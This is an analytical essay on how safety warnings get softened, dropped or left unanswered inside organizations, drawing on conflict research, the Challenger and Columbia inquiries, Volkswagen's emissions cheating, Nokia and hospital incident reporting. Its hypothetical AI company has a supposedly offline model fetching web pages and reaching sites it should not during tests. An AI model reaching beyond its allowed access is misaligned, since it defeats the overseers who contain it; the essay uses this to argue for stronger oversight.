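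For years textbooks taught that relationship conflict hurts teams and task conflict helps them. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, pooled 30 studies and found that both went with worse performance, to about the same degree. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, repeated the exercise with 116 studies of 8,880 groups, and task conflict came out neutral. The newest and largest analysis, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, uses 268 samples and is negative again. These are the average correlations with team performance, where −1 would mean that more conflict always went with worse performance and 0 means no relationship:

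| Type of conflict | 2003 (30 studies) | 2012 (116 studies) | Newest (268 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | −.23 | −.01 | −.09 |
| Relationship | −.22 | −.16 | −.28 |
| Process | not included | −.15 | −.33 |
| Status | not included | not included | −.38 |

A manager could use these findings to make a respectable case for avoiding conflict. Task conflict brings no benefit on average, and it tends to turn into personal conflict. The two had a correlation of .54 in the 2003 analysis, and task conflict did more damage where they overlapped strongly (−.35) than where they overlapped weakly (−.10). People also think less well when they are angry, and De Dreu and Weingart cite an experiment in which participants who expected a hostile negotiation became less flexible and less creative than those who expected a cooperative one.

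There is evidence for avoiding relationship conflict. *Managing Relationship Conflict and the Effectiveness of Organizational Teams* (De Dreu and Van Vianen, 2001) compared three responses to it in teams doing complex, non-routine work: talking it through, fighting it out and avoiding it. The teams that avoided it functioned best. Talking it through was associated with worse results, perhaps because people who strongly dislike each other seldom find a solution by discussing the conflict.

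I find most of this convincing as advice about personal friction, but it doesn't stretch to safety decisions.

De Dreu and Van Vianen studied avoidance as a response to personal quarrels. A chief executive can stay out of such quarrels and still decide whether the tests continue.

The performance measures don't fit either. Researchers typically used output, decision quality, financial results or ratings by supervisors and team members, none of which would reliably reflect a rare accident. A team that meets Monday's deadline because nobody brought up the filter counts as a high performer until the filter is needed.

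It is also unclear whether the disagreement caused the poor results. De Dreu and Weingart acknowledge that failing teams have more to argue about. In the newest analysis, the link between task conflict and poor performance was weaker by .14 when researchers measured the two at different times, and by .18 when someone other than the team rated its performance. Both differences are larger than the average effect of −.09. Correlations were also .29 more favorable in studies that asked about debates rather than conflict in general.

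Experiments, which are better at isolating causes, tend to favor disagreement. De Dreu and Weingart cite work showing that groups made better decisions when their members initially had different preferences, and that people made better judgments after hearing a devil's advocate. The benefit seems to require that the argument stay mild, and it shrinks as people get angrier. There is weaker evidence that top teams in particular benefit from debate. De Wit and colleagues found a slightly positive correlation for them (.09, with a margin of error that included zero), but Yuan and colleagues found no difference between top teams and others.

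All these analyses measure how much conflict a team has. DeChurch and colleagues (2013) point out that researchers have paid much less attention to how teams deal with it, which is the part a leader controls. If the chief executive avoids discussing the filter, the disagreement about it remains. The head of safety still thinks the tests are dangerous and now also thinks the chief executive is evasive, so the task conflict has become partly personal.

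Some disputes calm down if people leave them overnight. A safety decision can wait like this if the chief executive first stops the tests and says when the argument will resume.

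## How warnings weaken as they pass through managers: Challenger and Columbia

The best-documented cases of managers dropping or softening a warning on its way up come from NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts on board. Engineers had told managers about the danger before both accidents, and the official inquiries traced each warning from person to person.

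### What NASA knew about the O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. The presidential commission that investigated, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in the right booster rocket that let hot gas escape. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, which had to press into place within a fraction of a second of ignition.

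Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised Thiokol, had seen damaged O-ring seals after earlier flights. In December 1982 NASA classified the seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after gas had got past one ring and eroded the second, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row.

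NASA had several levels of review that were supposed to bring such problems to senior managers. The project managers at Marshall reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. Aldrich testified that Marshall didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had to log it and track it from flight to flight. The Presidential Commission went through several inches of paper from Challenger's readiness reviews and found no mention of the problem.

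### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, met a group of alarmed engineers and then called Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site. McDonald called a manager from Marshall, who called Judson Lovingood. Lovingood then called Stanley Reinartz, the head of Marshall's shuttle office and Mulloy's boss. The engineers' concern reached Reinartz through these four calls within about an hour and a half.

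The warning lost some of its force in the conference call that followed at 5:45 p.m. Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, heard Thiokol recommend a delay, while Reinartz heard "some questions and issues" that people needed to look into. Lovingood urged him to alert Aldrich. Reinartz didn't, and he told the commission that the decision was his.

A second call began at 8:45 p.m., with about 14 charts from Thiokol's engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's experts on the seals, explained that a cold O-ring hardens and may not seal in time. He later compared it to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". The coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), had left thick black soot behind the first ring. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the cold launch had been much worse, but he couldn't put a number on the danger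 when asked. He and a colleague had been trying to get the test data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and remarked at some point that NASA might not be able to fly until April. He later doubted that anyone in Utah had heard that remark. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took thirty.

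During the break, Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster rejoined the call and read out reasons for launching. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

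Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had moved. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready to fly. That night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not have met that standard even though they were right. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of Challenger's joints held in the cold, so a proof that the joints would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

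After that, the warning hardly reached anyone more senior. McDonald kept arguing with Reinartz and Mulloy, who told him that it was not his concern. Around 11:30 p.m. the two called Aldrich and discussed ice on the launch pad and weather at sea that might delay recovery of the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. Lucas had no formal part in the launch decision and told neither Aldrich nor Moore. The launch team met at 9 a.m. and discussed the ice on the pad.

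Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said NASA would not have launched if he had. Officials have an obvious reason to say this after seven deaths, but the commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. NASA (2013) estimates that the piece measured 21 to 27 inches by 12 to 18 inches. The foam broke open the heat shield on the wing's leading edge, and the shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth on 1 February. NASA's managers had two weeks to find the damage, much longer than the one night Challenger's managers had.

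Foam had been coming off the shuttle's external tanks since the first flight, although the design rules forbade it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), cameras had recorded it on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers declined for the first time to classify a loss from that part of the tank as an "in-flight anomaly", a label that would have required them to resolve the problem before the next launch. They asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight.

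Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after launch but couldn't see what it had done to the wing. The Debris Assessment Team tried to estimate the damage with a mathematical tool called Crater. Earlier tests of Crater had used objects of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick. The team discounted this result because Crater had tended to overestimate damage in tests, but they wanted pictures from military telescopes or satellites to be sure.

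Shuttle staff made three requests for images of Columbia, and all three were weaker because they went through informal channels. The group that had found the foam strike asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida. A contractor's manager phoned Lambert Austin, who was in charge of shuttle integration in Houston. Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed his own engineering department, which was outside the mission's chain of command. Hale and Austin each contacted the military unofficially. When Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, found out, she asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether they had a "requirement" for images. They all said no, and NASA withdrew the request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

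Rocha's team took this as a refusal of its own request, although the accident board found that it was partly a response to Hale's. Somebody told the team that it could still get images if it had a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. Once again, engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe before managers would act, but they needed the images to find out how bad the damage was.

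That afternoon Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warning of "potentially grave hazards". He cited NASA's own safety posters, which told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day an official from mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha said no, because he thought the same managers would have to approve them. Other team members told the board that they feared ridicule from peers and managers if they spoke up.

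### How the Columbia meetings were run

The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day, but it met five times in 16 days. At 7 a.m. on 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the debris analysis that some stood in the hallway. The analysts stressed how uncertain they were about where the foam had hit and whether the Crater model could handle such a large object. An hour later Don McCormack, who had attended the briefing, summarized it for Ham's meeting from memory, without the charts.

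Before McCormack spoke, another manager mentioned that the crew had been sent a message of "no concerns". McCormack said that there was "a lot of uncertainty" but that the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant no catastrophic damage and perhaps some tiles to replace. McCormack agreed, but then said the damage to the tiles could be significant. When Ham asked what he meant, he described a large missing area. She asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?", meaning a repair between flights, and he said, "Right." Nobody asked about the assumptions behind the analysis. People listening by phone complained that they couldn't hear the tile expert, Calvin Schomburg, so Ham told them what he had said. The minutes didn't mention the foam.

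Ham relied heavily on Schomburg, who knew about tiles but was not an expert on the panels along the wing's leading edge. His standing with managers gave his opinion more weight than the doubts of a team they had given no authority. NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but did not press the question. The agency's top safety official left the decision about images to the shuttle managers.

The engineers did not know that the wing had a hole in it. Two days after the meeting, Rocha wrote that the last part of the analysis showed no safety problem. When a manager asked a group of engineers directly on 27 January, they all agreed, although most still wanted pictures. They couldn't trust their own answer without a photograph, and that is harder to pass on than "stop". Ham had also said on 21 January that "there is not much we can do about it". The board disagreed. It described a rescue by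 another shuttle and an improvised repair, either of which might have saved the crew if NASA had found the damage early.

### A simple model of lost warnings

Suppose that a concern has to pass through k managers, and that each of them passes it on with probability q. If their choices are independent, the chance that it arrives is

**q × q × … × q = qᵏ**

If a concern has to go through four managers to reach the decision-maker, and each manager passes on 80% of the concerns they hear, only about 41% (0.8⁴) will arrive. More than half would never get there, even though each manager could truthfully say that they pass on most of what they hear.

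| Managers in the chain | q = 0.95 | q = 0.90 | q = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

A warning can also fail because managers soften it, even if they all pass it on. If the engineer who saw a supposedly offline model fetch a web page sends a warning with an urgency of 10, and each manager takes 20% off to sound reasonable, the urgency falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, and then 4.1 after the fourth manager. If the chief executive stops a test only at 5 or above, the test continues. Every warning that starts at 10 would fail this way, whereas 41% would get through if each manager instead passed on 80% of warnings unchanged. With one fewer manager, the warning would have reached the chief executive at 5.1, which is high enough to stop the test.

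A second warning on the morning of Challenger's launch lost much of its urgency when managers passed it on. Rocco Petrone, a division president at Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, worried that ice from the launch pad might hit it. From California, he told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. One of them told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich, NASA's shuttle program manager, took this to mean a small extra risk, and noted that Rockwell had not asked him to stop the launch. The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous. Although the ice did not cause the accident, the Commission also criticized NASA for launching with so much of it on the pad.

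The numbers in the model are invented, and real chains differ from it in several ways.

q varies from person to person, so an average for the chain would hide the link where a warning stopped. Thiokol's concern got through four phone calls on 27 January and then stopped with Reinartz.

Managers' choices also aren't independent. If they were, and three requests each had a 41% chance of arriving, at least one would get through 79% of the time. With Columbia, Austin told Ham about the requests, but by then they were no longer linked to the engineers who needed the pictures. Sending the same concern by three routes helps less when all of them lead to one person who asks the wrong people about it.

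The formula also does not account for a manager who reverses the message. Thiokol's managers faxed NASA a recommendation to launch, signed by Kilminster, and it reassured Lucas the next morning.

Filtering is part of a manager's job. Mulloy testified that his level dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich, which must be true of any large project. If managers forwarded everything, the people at the top would have to do the filtering themselves, with less time and less technical knowledge. So a higher q helps only for serious concerns, which managers have to be able to recognize.

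### Vaughan's rival explanation

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, thinks that NASA's people had largely lost the ability to recognize them. *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan's 1996 book, popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance", which Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, explains as the way departures from safety rules become ingrained in an organization. It happens in small steps:

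1. Something goes wrong that the design does not allow for, such as soot behind an O-ring.
2. Engineers study it, make a repair or find a margin of safety, and conclude that the risk is acceptable.
3. The next flights come back, which seems to confirm the conclusion.
4. The damage now counts as normal, and people compare the next, slightly worse case with that and no longer with the original design.

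Warnings can weaken without anyone hiding anything or knowingly breaking a rule. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", Vaughan writes in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* says Vaughan's book attacks the usual story that managers under pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) notes that Vaughan also blames the scattering of knowledge among groups that kept it to themselves.

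In an AI company, the first unauthorized web request might be an incident, the fifth a "known sandbox issue" and the twentieth a line that nobody reads. A manager who drops the twentieth report is not avoiding an argument, because as far as that manager can see there is nothing to argue about. (Whether people misread a danger sign or had simply got used to it is also a question about OpenAI's Hugging Face breach in 2026.)

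For Challenger, Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the last night. Even Boisjoly said he had a "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. But he never fully accepted the risk. According to the Online Ethics Center, he warned in a memo before the accident that "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". On 27 January the engineers said clearly that this launch was outside their experience. In support of Vaughan's account, Hardy testified that the discussion was much like those before other launches, with hard questions and demands for data. But Lund and Boisjoly, who had sat through many of those earlier discussions, both remembered that this time the burden of proof was reversed.

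The warning was hardly suppressed on the call itself, since Hardy said that anyone could speak and Boisjoly agreed that he had had his say. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer", although Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. Suppression better describes what happened afterwards, if Reinartz and Mulloy kept the dispute from Aldrich on purpose. Mulloy explained that the dispute was a matter for his level and had been resolved. He may have been sincere, but someone who wanted to avoid another argument before the launch could have said the same.

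Conflict avoidance explains only part of how the Challenger warnings weakened. Participants argued about the O-rings for more than two hours, some of them rudely, so they were not avoiding conflict then. But Thiokol's managers gave way when their customer objected, and by morning a dispute that had involved dozens of people was treated as settled. The commission was also troubled by a "propensity" at Marshall to contain serious problems and solve them internally, which is evidence of a habit extending beyond that night. Managers may have kept problems to themselves because they were proud of solving them or worried about the schedule, however, rather than to avoid conflict. The testimony doesn't establish their reason.

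Normalization fits Columbia more closely, though *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, applies Vaughan's phrase to both disasters. Managers had watched foam fall off for two decades and seen every shuttle hit by it come home. But they were less sure that foam was safe than they appeared. On 21 January Ham wrote of the argument for flying after the previous foam strike, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The next day, after the request for images had been cancelled, she asked whether NASA could say that foam was never dense enough to endanger the shuttle. Austin replied "NO" and named the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. People who sincerely think a risk is acceptable may stop looking for evidence against it, but Ham asked for that evidence, got it, and did not renew the request for images.

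The schedule may account for some of this. NASA had promised to launch a major part of the space station by 19 February 2004 and had no days to spare. The board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next flight. Little suggests that she wanted to silence anyone. She said afterwards that she hadn't known the team wanted images, and the board agreed that the cancellation was not meant as a final answer to the team.

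There is also no good evidence that Ham avoided arguments, since nobody on the Debris Assessment Team started one with her. The clearest signs of conflict avoidance come from lower in the organization. Rocha did not send his e-mail, and his team considered adding a slide about the images to its presentation but decided against it. At another NASA center, an engineer who had simulated a landing with two flat tires sent his encouraging results to a wide audience but the worst ones only to his managers and a few colleagues. Ham made it easier to stay quiet by settling the question with Schomburg in her office and then summarizing his view in the meeting. To find out whether anyone disagreed, she would have had to ask the team that had done the analysis.

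Teaching Ham or Mulloy to tolerate disagreement might have helped the engineers who already had doubts. It would not have helped on the flights where engineers and managers agreed that the damage was normal, because nobody was dissenting. For those flights, NASA needed people who judged the shuttle against its original requirements and had no launch date to meet. After Columbia, the accident board proposed an independent technical authority to do this.

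## Silence under leaders who punish bad news: Volkswagen

Unlike NASA's engineers, who couldn't be sure that the foam had damaged the shuttle, engineers at the carmaker Volkswagen knew that their diesel cars broke US pollution limits, because some of them had written the software that hid the excess emissions.

Volkswagen's leaders also had a reputation for confrontation rather than for avoiding arguments. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive from 2007 to 2015, was known for harshness. The court record contains less evidence than one might expect for a popular explanation of the scandal, which is that employees were too frightened to speak up.

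### What the engineers built

The most detailed official account is a statement of facts attached to the plea agreement that Volkswagen signed with the US Justice Department in January 2017. Volkswagen accepted the statement as true, and it relies heavily on an investigation that the company commissioned from the law firm Jones Day, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*. The statement refers to people by letter, and its "supervisors" are senior employees below the management board, so it neither accuses nor clears Winterkorn.

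In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a 2-liter diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides would soon apply in full. According to the agreed facts, the supervisors realized that they could not design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. This differs from the common explanation that they couldn't meet the limits within the budget and the schedule. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, faced a similar trade-off with a 3-liter engine that cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution. Using enough of the solution would have meant a bigger tank, a smaller trunk and more frequent servicing.

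So the engineers used software to cheat on emissions tests. US regulators test cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected the pattern, it switched the car to a mode that met the limits. On the road, it turned the emissions controls down, and the cars sometimes emitted at least 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US standards allowed. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015.

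### Who objected, and what they were told

Employees raised concerns inside the company at least five times:

| Date | What employees raised | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | An engineer warned colleagues by e-mail that the software, borrowed from Audi, was purely a way to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used" | One supervisor authorized it during 2006 despite such concerns |
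| November 2006 | Engineers, backed by their own bosses, took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand | The head decided to continue and told them, in substance, not to get caught |
| October 2007 | The emissions team argued about the project in a "contentious meeting" with the next head | The head let it proceed, knowing that the cars could pass only with the software |
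| July 2012 | Engineers told two supervisors, separately, that the software was probably damaging exhaust systems | Both told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it |
| By April 2013 | Employees questioned a plan to detect tests more reliably by checking whether the steering wheel was turning | The head of engine development for the whole company approved the plan |

Most of these concerns reached supervisors who had the authority to act and who clearly overruled them. Concealment followed. The supervisors had the information they needed and did not avoid the argument.

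The agreed facts contain no shouting, threats or dismissals. There may still have been some, since prosecutors had to prove that people knew about the cheating, not why they stopped objecting. Fear may explain why the objections went no further, but there are other possible reasons. After November 2006, anyone who objected again would have been accusing a senior manager of deliberate fraud, and many of the engineers had worked on the software themselves. In 2015, when Volkswagen was preparing to confess, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, partly to protect themselves from prosecution, a motive they would have had however their bosses treated them.

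Regulators began asking questions after researchers at West Virginia University found in 2014 that two Volkswagen models emitted up to about 40 times the limit on the road. Employees handling those questions told a quality supervisor how large the fines could be if regulators learned the truth. Supervisors chose to keep hiding it, and for more than a year the company gave regulators false explanations. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for a meeting with California's regulators. The next day an employee ignored the script and revealed that the cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. This was almost nine years after the engineers first took their objections to the head of engine development.

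### The defense and the courts

Winterkorn resigned in September 2015, saying he was not aware of any wrongdoing on his part. That November, Volkswagen denied that the 3-liter engines had software "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner". Seventeen days later, Audi admitted that they did. Oman Observer's *VW pleads guilty, pays $4.3bn in US dieselgate* reported that when the company settled with the US authorities, Winterkorn's successor, Matthias Müller, said Volkswagen deeply regretted the behavior behind the crisis. The plea agreement forbids the company from publicly contradicting the agreed facts, so the lack of a later denial is weak evidence of what its managers believe.

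Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the US Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees. James Liang, an engineer, had already admitted that he helped design the software after he and others realized they couldn't meet the emissions limits. Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. If the monitor found signs of new misconduct involving senior managers, the agreement favored reporting it directly to US authorities rather than to the company.

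The German cases are still going on. In 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. Two received prison terms and two received suspended sentences, and appeals are pending. On 24 November 2026 the same court opened the last of five large fraud trials, with hearings planned until December 2028, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. Prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the software and failing in their duty to stop the production and sale of more than nine million cars. Until the verdicts are final, it will remain unclear how far up the company people knew about the software.

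### Nokia: reports that got better on the way up

Better evidence on fear comes from Nokia. The Finnish phone maker's share of the world's smartphone sales fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010 as it failed to match Apple's iPhone. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) drew on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. It found that top managers feared competitors and investors, while middle managers feared their bosses and each other. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, was notorious for shouting at people, and another executive once pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it.

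These fears fed each other:

1. Top managers, alarmed by the iPhone, demanded new phones faster, without telling staff how serious the threat was.
2. Middle managers promised dates that they privately thought impossible. Some voiced doubts first and gave in under pressure.
3. Their reports became rosier than the work. One manager remembered a supervisor asking for the points on a chart to be moved to make it look better.
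4. Top managers believed the reports, saw no reason to change course, and pressed harder.

One top manager recalled that phones came out a year or two late, but that people always said they were a month or two away. Because the finish seemed so close, nobody started improvements that would have taken six months. Some units also kept quiet about their own delays, hoping another unit would have to admit to one first.

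The top managers knew little about software, so they couldn't tell from a demonstration how much work remained. Vuori and Huy contrast them with Apple's Steve Jobs, who also scared people but understood the iPhone too well for them to mislead him easily. By the same logic, frightened subordinates would find it somewhat harder to mislead an AI company's chief executive who reads the test logs. But that executive may still be reluctant to settle an argument about what the logs show.

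Vuori and Huy interviewed people after Nokia had lost, when a frightening boss was a convenient explanation. They tried to correct for this by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking their accounts against internal documents. Of 23 interviewees who saw the resulting model, 21 agreed with it. The researchers also sent a summary to 331 former managers. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the findings, but the low response rate makes this weaker evidence.

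Fear only partly explains the silence at Nokia. Many middle managers sincerely thought that the iPhone was a bad phone, because the first version lacked fast mobile internet. Others avoided conflict with colleagues, staying quiet to preserve what one of them called the "consensus atmosphere". *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) summarizes a second study by the same researchers, based on 120 interviews. It credits Nokia's board with later building trust through new rules for talking with top managers.

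According to the same summary, the board also had managers work out many options instead of one and nudged them to look at data that contradicted their gut feelings.

### Telling the two kinds of silence apart

Leaders who punish bad news and leaders who avoid conflict can produce results that look identical from outside. People hide problems from a leader who punishes bad news, so that leader may be surprised when one comes out. When a leader avoids conflict, people may report the problem but get no decision.

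At each of two hypothetical AI companies, a model reaches a website it shouldn't in 40 tests. The first company's chief executive humiliates anyone who brings bad news. Staff report only 4 of the 40 cases, and the chief executive stops the test each time. The second company's chief executive warmly thanks everyone who brings bad news. Staff report 30 cases, and the chief executive stops the test in 4 of them and puts off a decision on the other 26. Both companies stopped 4 of the 40 tests, so an investigator has to count the reports and find out what happened to each one to see the difference.

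| What to look for | Punishing leader | Avoidant leader |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that reached the leader | Few, and rosier than the engineers' own files | Many, and close to the engineers' own files |
| The leader's response | Reprimands, angry meetings, quick orders | Thanks, unanswered messages, items moved from one agenda to the next |
| People who reported problems | Some lost duties or promotions soon afterwards | Most kept their jobs but stopped reporting |
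| Change under a new leader | More reports, once people trust the newcomer | Quick decisions on old reports |

Volkswagen's engine department doesn't fit well in either column. Supervisors received the reports and told employees to carry on. An explicit order like that is the best sign that a leader overruled a concern.

Written records can be misleading. Minutes rarely record shouting, and Nokia's staff kept their true feelings out of e-mails because they suspected that the company was reading them. A leader may also have answered a message by phone, leaving no written reply. An investigator would therefore also need to ask the sender and the leader separately what happened after the message was sent.

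### When one leader does both

Some leaders avoid confronting a critic in person and remove them later. The hypothetical chief executive, for example, never refused the head of safety anything but let the job shrink. A reorganization can remove a critic in a day, without the leader having to answer the objection.

An investigator would need to compare when each person objected, whether anyone replied, and when that person's job changed. There would be no reprimands to find, and unanswered messages alone would not reveal the penalty. Because people change jobs for many reasons, the comparison should include colleagues of similar rank who did not object. If 3 of 10 critics lost duties within six months, compared with 5 of 100 others, the leader should explain the difference, though ten people are too few to establish that critics were punished.

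This combination is harder to repair than either habit alone. In the earlier inequality for speaking up, the leader has both lowered the chance that a warning works and raised the personal harm the engineer expects from giving it. With the same invented numbers, the engineer expects 5 points of benefit and 50 of harm. Full protection from retaliation would cut the harm only to 10, and prompt decisions would raise the benefit only to 30, so neither is enough alone. The engineer speaks up only if the company provides both, because the benefit of 30 then exceeds the harm of 10.

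## Reports that are filed and never answered: the experience of hospitals

For decades, hospitals have asked staff to report accidents and near misses in writing, and outsiders have repeatedly checked what happened to those reports. Hospitals are therefore a good place to study the pattern expected under a leader who avoids conflict, in which warnings arrive but nobody decides what to do about them.

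### From the form to the answer

Suppose that a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner, because the pharmacy stocks two strengths in nearly identical boxes. The patient recovers. If the reporting system works, five things happen next:

1. The nurse fills in a form about what happened and how much harm it did.
2. The ward manager or the hospital's risk department grades the event and decides whether to investigate.
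3. Investigators talk to the staff involved and find out about the boxes.
4. Someone with authority over the pharmacy has the two strengths stored apart.
5. The hospital tells the nurse what has changed, and warns the other wards.

US hospitals must do most of this to meet the rules of Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. According to HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, they have to track errors and harmful events, analyze the causes, take preventive action and provide feedback throughout the hospital.

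In 2012 the inspector general published a test of these systems, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Reviewers had already identified harmful events in a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. They then asked the hospitals for their own incident reports on the same events. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but staff had reported only an estimated 14% of the events. Levy (2012), in *Tracking Adverse Events*, adds that 28 of the 40 reported events led to an investigation and 5 to a change of policy. Combining these figures gives a rough idea of what happens to 100 harmful events:

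| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers harm | 100 |
| Staff report it | 14 |
| The hospital investigates | about 10 |
| The hospital changes a policy | about 2 |

Not every harmful event calls for a new policy, and 40 reports are a small sample. Fear and a sense of futility also explain less of the underreporting than one might expect. According to *Most hospital errors unreported, HHS says*, administrators said staff didn't report 61 of every 100 events because they didn't see them as something to report. Another 25 were of a kind staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Fear or futility could easily explain those 25, but staff probably needed a clearer definition of harm to report most of the 61.

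A 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals missed about half of the harmful events in a sample from October 2018. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier result, because the inspector general now counted every way a hospital might notice harm, not just staff reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals mostly caught events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), methods that don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up. But hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 events for which there was enough information, and they were no more likely to catch severe harm than temporary harm.

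Reports can go unanswered because there are too many of them. A team that can review 20 reports a week but receives 25 will be 260 behind after a year, even if nobody on it is avoiding conflict. A leader who dislikes arguments may have little reason to fix the backlog, since they don't have to settle a dispute while the report about it is still in the queue.

### Why a low count can be bad news

As a doctoral student in the 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a team studying medication errors at two hospitals. She expected nursing units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors. Her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, instead reports that, across eight units, those whose nurses rated their manager and teamwork more highly had more recorded errors. The rates differed about tenfold between the highest and lowest units.

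Edmondson suspected that the better units recorded more errors only because their staff were more willing to talk about them. She sent a research assistant, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, to observe the units and interview staff. The assistant's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. In the less open units, nurses described being blamed for mistakes.

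The reasoning fits on one line:

**recorded errors = actual errors × share of errors that come to light**

A hospital unit that makes 20 errors and reports 90% of them has 18 on record. A unit that makes 40 errors and reports 20% of them has 8 on record, so it looks more than twice as safe although it makes twice as many errors. A chief executive who praises the second unit for its low count teaches the first unit to report less.

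Edmondson's explanation is an inference, because the study covered only eight units and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. It is plausible because the assistant reached the same ranking without seeing the data. Still, a high count may mean that a unit is dangerous. To interpret a count, managers need a second measure that doesn't depend on staff reports, such as the record reviews that the inspector general used.

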